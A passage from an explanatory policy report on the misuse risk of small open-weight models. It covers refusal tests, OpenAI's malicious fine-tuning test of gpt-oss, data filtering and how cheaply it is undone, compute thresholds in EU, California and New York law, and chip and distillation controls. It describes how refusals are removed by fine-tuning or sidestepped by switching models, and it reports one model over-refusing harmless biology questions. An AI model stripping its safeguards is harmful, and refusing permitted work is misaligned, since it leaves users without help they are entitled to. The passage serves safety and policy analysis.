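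Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The low scores are some evidence for this, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped. For misuse, a rare high scorer matters more than the median participant, and ten people per group are too few to estimate how rare high scorers are. Beam also refuses dangerous requests much more often than Kimi K3, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

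RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more pessimistic, arguing that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. It bases this partly on the advice models gave in a virus-recovery test case. The laboratory trial shows that good advice is often not enough for a novice, but it doesn't show how much the same advice would help someone with laboratory training.

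### What a download removes

A hosting company can monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw a model, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computer. Further training can also remove the model's built-in refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore stresses that open-weight releases are irreversible.

Many open models refuse little to begin with. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them. The most cautious open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b refused 37.1%. The most permissive model in the test gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 requests, and combining it with other models raised the total only to 388.

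The test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it measures willingness and not ability. Still, it shows why one developer's caution achieves little by itself, since a user refused by one model can try another without any technical skill. Strict refusals also have a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless biology questions in the same test, while most models answered more than 98%.

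Reflection AI later ran the same test with different graders and measured a refusal rate of 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b figure is 14 points higher than the one Marshall and colleagues found, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable. Neither study shows how a model would behave after someone had modified it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to answer that question. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and measured the result, but did not release that version.

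A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for concern if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this threshold. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

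The team concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach the High level.

This was a much more demanding test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it relied on benchmarks and did not test what people could do with the modified model. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The study also focused on the 120-billion-parameter version, and its result doesn't apply to stronger models released since.

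Later developers have reached similar conclusions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes public and private tests of chemical and biological ability and concludes that releasing the company's programming model was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase over comparable open models. It based this rating largely on benchmarks, refusal tests and its 20-person trial, which tested Beam with its safety training in place, although an attacker could remove that training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning.

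OpenAI and Reflection AI both gave weight to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. This is a sensible way to judge one model, because withholding it achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. But each release can raise the baseline for the next, so every new model can be slightly more capable than the last and still pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases of this kind can add up to a substantial one.

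### Removing dangerous text before training

If safeguards added after training are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge and some on unfiltered data.

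The filter worked in two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

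O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The standard multiple-choice set was a poor measure because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

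The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted this better than any model whose only safeguards were added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a large improvement on a weak baseline, but the resistance is modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. *Deep Ignorance* may also overstate what filtering itself achieves. *Removing Information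 Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that part of the measured resistance could come from how a model's parameters are arranged rather than from the missing information.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. However, none of the defences withstood the strongest combined attack.

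This failure matters particularly for small models, which use search to make up for missing knowledge. A filtered model with a search tool can read the papers its developer removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have searched without the model, but some users who can find the papers still need a model to explain them.

### Does filtering work better in small models?

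The evidence so far suggests that it is harder to keep knowledge out of small models than large ones, even though small models have less room for facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual medical tokens rather than whole documents, so that a useful article with one medical passage could stay in the data.

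To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth as much computing for training. When whole documents were filtered instead, it would need about one-thirtieth as much. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins (a correlation, with a maximum of 1) rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

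Filtering has little effect on a small model's knowledge of the topic because an unfiltered small model has little such knowledge either. As models grow, unfiltered ones gain this knowledge quickly and filtered ones fall behind them. A filtered small model may therefore have less total knowledge of the topic than a filtered large one, even though filtering had less effect on it.

In the protein study, recovering the lost performance also took less computing for smaller models, with 3 billion parameters requiring three to six times as much as 650 million. But restoring even the largest model cost only about $80, so the difference would hardly stop anyone with the right data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* likewise reports that harmful knowledge can persist in filtered biological models, or be restored with common techniques.

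The models in these experiments all had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none used a mixture-of-experts design. It isn't known whether the effect of filtering depends on a model's total or active parameters. Another problem is that the contest models learned from millions of answers written by much larger models. If a developer filtered a small model's original training text but then trained the model on biology answers from a larger, unfiltered one, it could learn some of what the filtering had removed.

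Other researchers are looking for alternatives to deleting data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way to concentrate knowledge of a topic, in this case biology, in a set of parameters that the developer can remove after training. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted users. *DETER* (2026) repeatedly suppresses unwanted knowledge during training, so that learning it later takes more work.

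Developers of the open models that people download have so far filtered training data cautiously. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets, so the remaining data was evidently enough to learn from. Reflection AI says it removed personal and sexual content from Beam's training data and will add filters for specific harms to future models.

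## Which rules reach a model that fits on one graphics card

Most laws on advanced AI models apply only if training used more than a certain amount of computing. Developers can estimate how much a model will use fairly easily, even before training starts. But the amount is a good guide to risk only as long as capable models need a lot of computing. The small models that reached gold-medal scores in 2026 used far less than the thresholds for the strictest rules.

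### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for the computation used to train a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model that generates language normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26.

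| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the full duties | none | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year |
| Developer's own later fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts |
| Training of a teacher model | doesn't count | not mentioned | not mentioned since March 2026 |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

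The revenue test determines how much a developer has to do once a model is above the threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and a plan for managing catastrophic risks. NVIDIA earns far more than that, but its revenue doesn't matter for a model below the threshold.

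New York's law originally went further by also covering smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs to have similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions. NVIDIA published Nemotron-Cascade 2 the same month.

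### Adding up the computing for a small model

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two are for running the model, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, using total parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use active parameters.

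NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the starting point for Cascade 2 and Nano-CC, on 25 trillion tokens. With 3.2 billion active parameters, that comes to

6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion = 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

This is about a twentieth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of the American one. NVIDIA would have needed 520 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Even if the formula used all 31.6 billion parameters, the result would be less than half the EU threshold.

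Post-training adds little, as these estimates show.

| Computing | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning Cascade 2 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Writing Cascade 2's fine-tuning data | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning Nano-CC | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for Nano-CC | 3 × 10^20 | 0.003% |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

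The third row assumes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote all the data and that Cascade 2 was trained on each example 1.5 times, which Yang and colleagues found worked best. The Nano-CC figures assume that every text had the maximum length. All the estimates leave out attention, which could double or triple the compute needed to train on very long texts, but post-training would still be a small part of the total.

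Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano-CC's single-answer score on the 2025 IOI and, by this estimate, added less than 4% to its training compute. A compute threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuned model would therefore also cover the much weaker model it started from.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training (European Commission, 2025). For Nemotron 3 Nano, that threshold is 1.6 × 10^23 operations, about nine times the estimate for Nano-CC's fine-tuning. An outside company could therefore have made the same improvement without taking on any of those duties.

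If a company can't find or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit for modifying a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations. Fine-tuning SU-01, the small mathematics model from Shanghai, used less than a hundredth of that.

### Should the teacher's computing count?

Under the EU guidelines, developers should generally count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must count the computing used to generate it, including any answers they threw away. They don't have to count the computing used to generate public synthetic data, train a teacher model, or train a model that grades answers.

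These exceptions lead to odd differences that have nothing to do with what a model can do. NVIDIA published Cascade 2's training data, so the computing used to generate it doesn't count. Ficek and colleagues could not release all of Nano-CC's data because of restrictions on redistribution, so the same kind of computing would count for that model.

There is a reasonable case for counting the teacher model's computing toward a small model's total, because most of the small models' contest ability came from imitating a larger one. But one teacher can be used to train hundreds of students, including weak ones, and its full computing total would count toward each of them. A developer using a public dataset may also be unable to find out how much computing the teacher used.

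Counting the teacher's training compute would probably not have brought Cascade 2 over the EU threshold. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens for the network Speciale descends from, which works out to a third of the threshold in compute. Adding Speciale's later training and Cascade 2's own would bring the total to roughly half, not counting gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a smaller share of the mathematics data. New York's deleted clause wouldn't have covered Cascade 2 either, because it applied only to students of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

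The thresholds therefore missed the teacher as well as its students.

### What EU law requires below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A model that fits on a gaming card is usually about a year behind them, so it is unlikely to qualify. The standard rises as the most advanced models get better, while the ability needed for a particular cyberattack stays the same unless defences improve. A small model could therefore become capable of serious harm and still be too far behind the best models to be designated.

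In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that another law may be needed then.

The EU threshold may also change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would spare many developers the extra duties but leave small models even further below it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because developers can get the same ability with less computing.

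Small contest models are trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, so the EU's basic rules for general-purpose models apply to them. But a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. The Commission justifies this exemption by saying that open models support research and innovation and that publishing the weights already provides transparency. The main remaining duties, which are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, don't deal with misuse.

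Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give developers a reason to obey the rules before they publish a model, but they don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

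### Chip controls

US export controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips, but Chinese developers had avoided them by renting NVIDIA chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

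Such controls affect large training runs far more than small ones. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned Nano-CC on 64 GB300 chips, each doing about 397 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the work in the table would take the same 64 chips the following times:

- **Fine-tuning Nano-CC:** about 8 days
- **Pre-training Nemotron 3 Nano:** about 7 months
- **Pre-training DeepSeek-V3:** about 4 years

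A developer with a few dozen chips can fine-tune a small model but can't realistically train a new teacher model. Running the finished model takes only a gaming graphics card that many people already own.

The controls could still slow the progress of small models by delaying the large open-weight models used to train them. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. Developers outside China also publish large models, so the controls would probably slow small models less than they slow Moonshot.

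### Limits on distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

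At talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and nobody has published a measurement that would show which view is right.

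A crackdown on copying closed models wouldn't directly affect the way Cascade 2 and SU-01 learned to write proofs. Their teacher was a model with public weights, which developers could run privately to generate as many answers as they liked. NVIDIA has also published Cascade 2's training data, which others can use without running a teacher. The crackdown would matter for small models mainly if it made the next open-weight teachers worse.

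It would also be hard to enforce if developers needed as little data as SU-01 did. Its fine-tuning set held less than 2.8 billion tokens, and NVIDIA's system generated slightly less than that figure for the 2026 IMO. A company hosting a closed model might notice one customer buying that much text, but a developer could split the purchase across many accounts.

### Release, hosting and materials

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one controls every copy. SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, but its security duty covers only unreleased weights. For models below the threshold, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a safety test before release.

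The laws also put few duties on sites that host models for download. Under the EU guidelines, the company that uploads a model is responsible for it, not the site that stores it. In New York, companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A site can still remove a dangerous model voluntarily, but as with ARTEX, copies could keep spreading.

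In biology, controls on materials matter whatever model a person has and however good its advice is. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and laboratories can restrict access to dangerous samples. A cyberattack needs no comparable material, so the closest equivalents are installing patches and limiting what an intruder can reach.

### The case for and against open release

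*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishing weights encourages innovation and competition, makes models easier to examine, and gives more people a say in how models behave. It also reviews research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds too little evidence to judge how much open models add to the risk from existing technology.

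The small contest models support parts of this argument. The SU-01 team built on other developers' published models and needed little hardware. A hospital can run a small model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else, and defenders can use one to check private code for flaws. A rule against publishing weights would remove these benefits along with the risks.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open release has usually been good for software and AI, but worry that some future models could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argue that developers should not publish such models, at least not at first, and should consider other ways of sharing them. The strongest argument for this approach is that a developer can publish a model later but can't take back one it has already published.

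The two sides disagree partly about what to compare a new model with when judging its marginal risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model's answer only if the information is publicly available from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer covered by the law therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because another open model would give the same one.

The case for restricting today's 30B-A3B models is weak. They already offer benefits for privacy and research, and there is little evidence that attackers depend on them. The case is stronger for large open-weight models, which are more capable and can also be used to train many smaller ones.

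### How long would a delay last?

If one developer withholds a small model, the delay lasts only until another publishes something similar. SU-01 appeared two months after Cascade 2 and didn't depend on it, so withholding Cascade 2 would have delayed small open models with a gold-medal score in mathematics by about two months. In programming, the next model of that size to reach a gold-medal score seems to have been Nano-CC in September, six months after Cascade 2. Both models came from NVIDIA, which could have caused a longer delay by withholding both.

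Withholding a teacher model could achieve more, because it delays all the student models that would have learned from it. But withholding Speciale alone might have had little effect on proof-writing, because DeepSeek had published another strong prover, DeepSeekMath-V2, only days earlier.

Even without restrictions, a small open model would probably take a year or more to match today's best closed model, given the forecasts for large open models and the extra months small ones need. A two-month delay would lengthen that period by up to a sixth. Those two months could be enough to test a model for dangerous abilities or to distribute an urgent patch.

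A delay of a year or more would need agreement among the main open-weight developers, including those in China and the United States. Each would have a commercial reason to publish first, and any one of them could end the delay by doing so.
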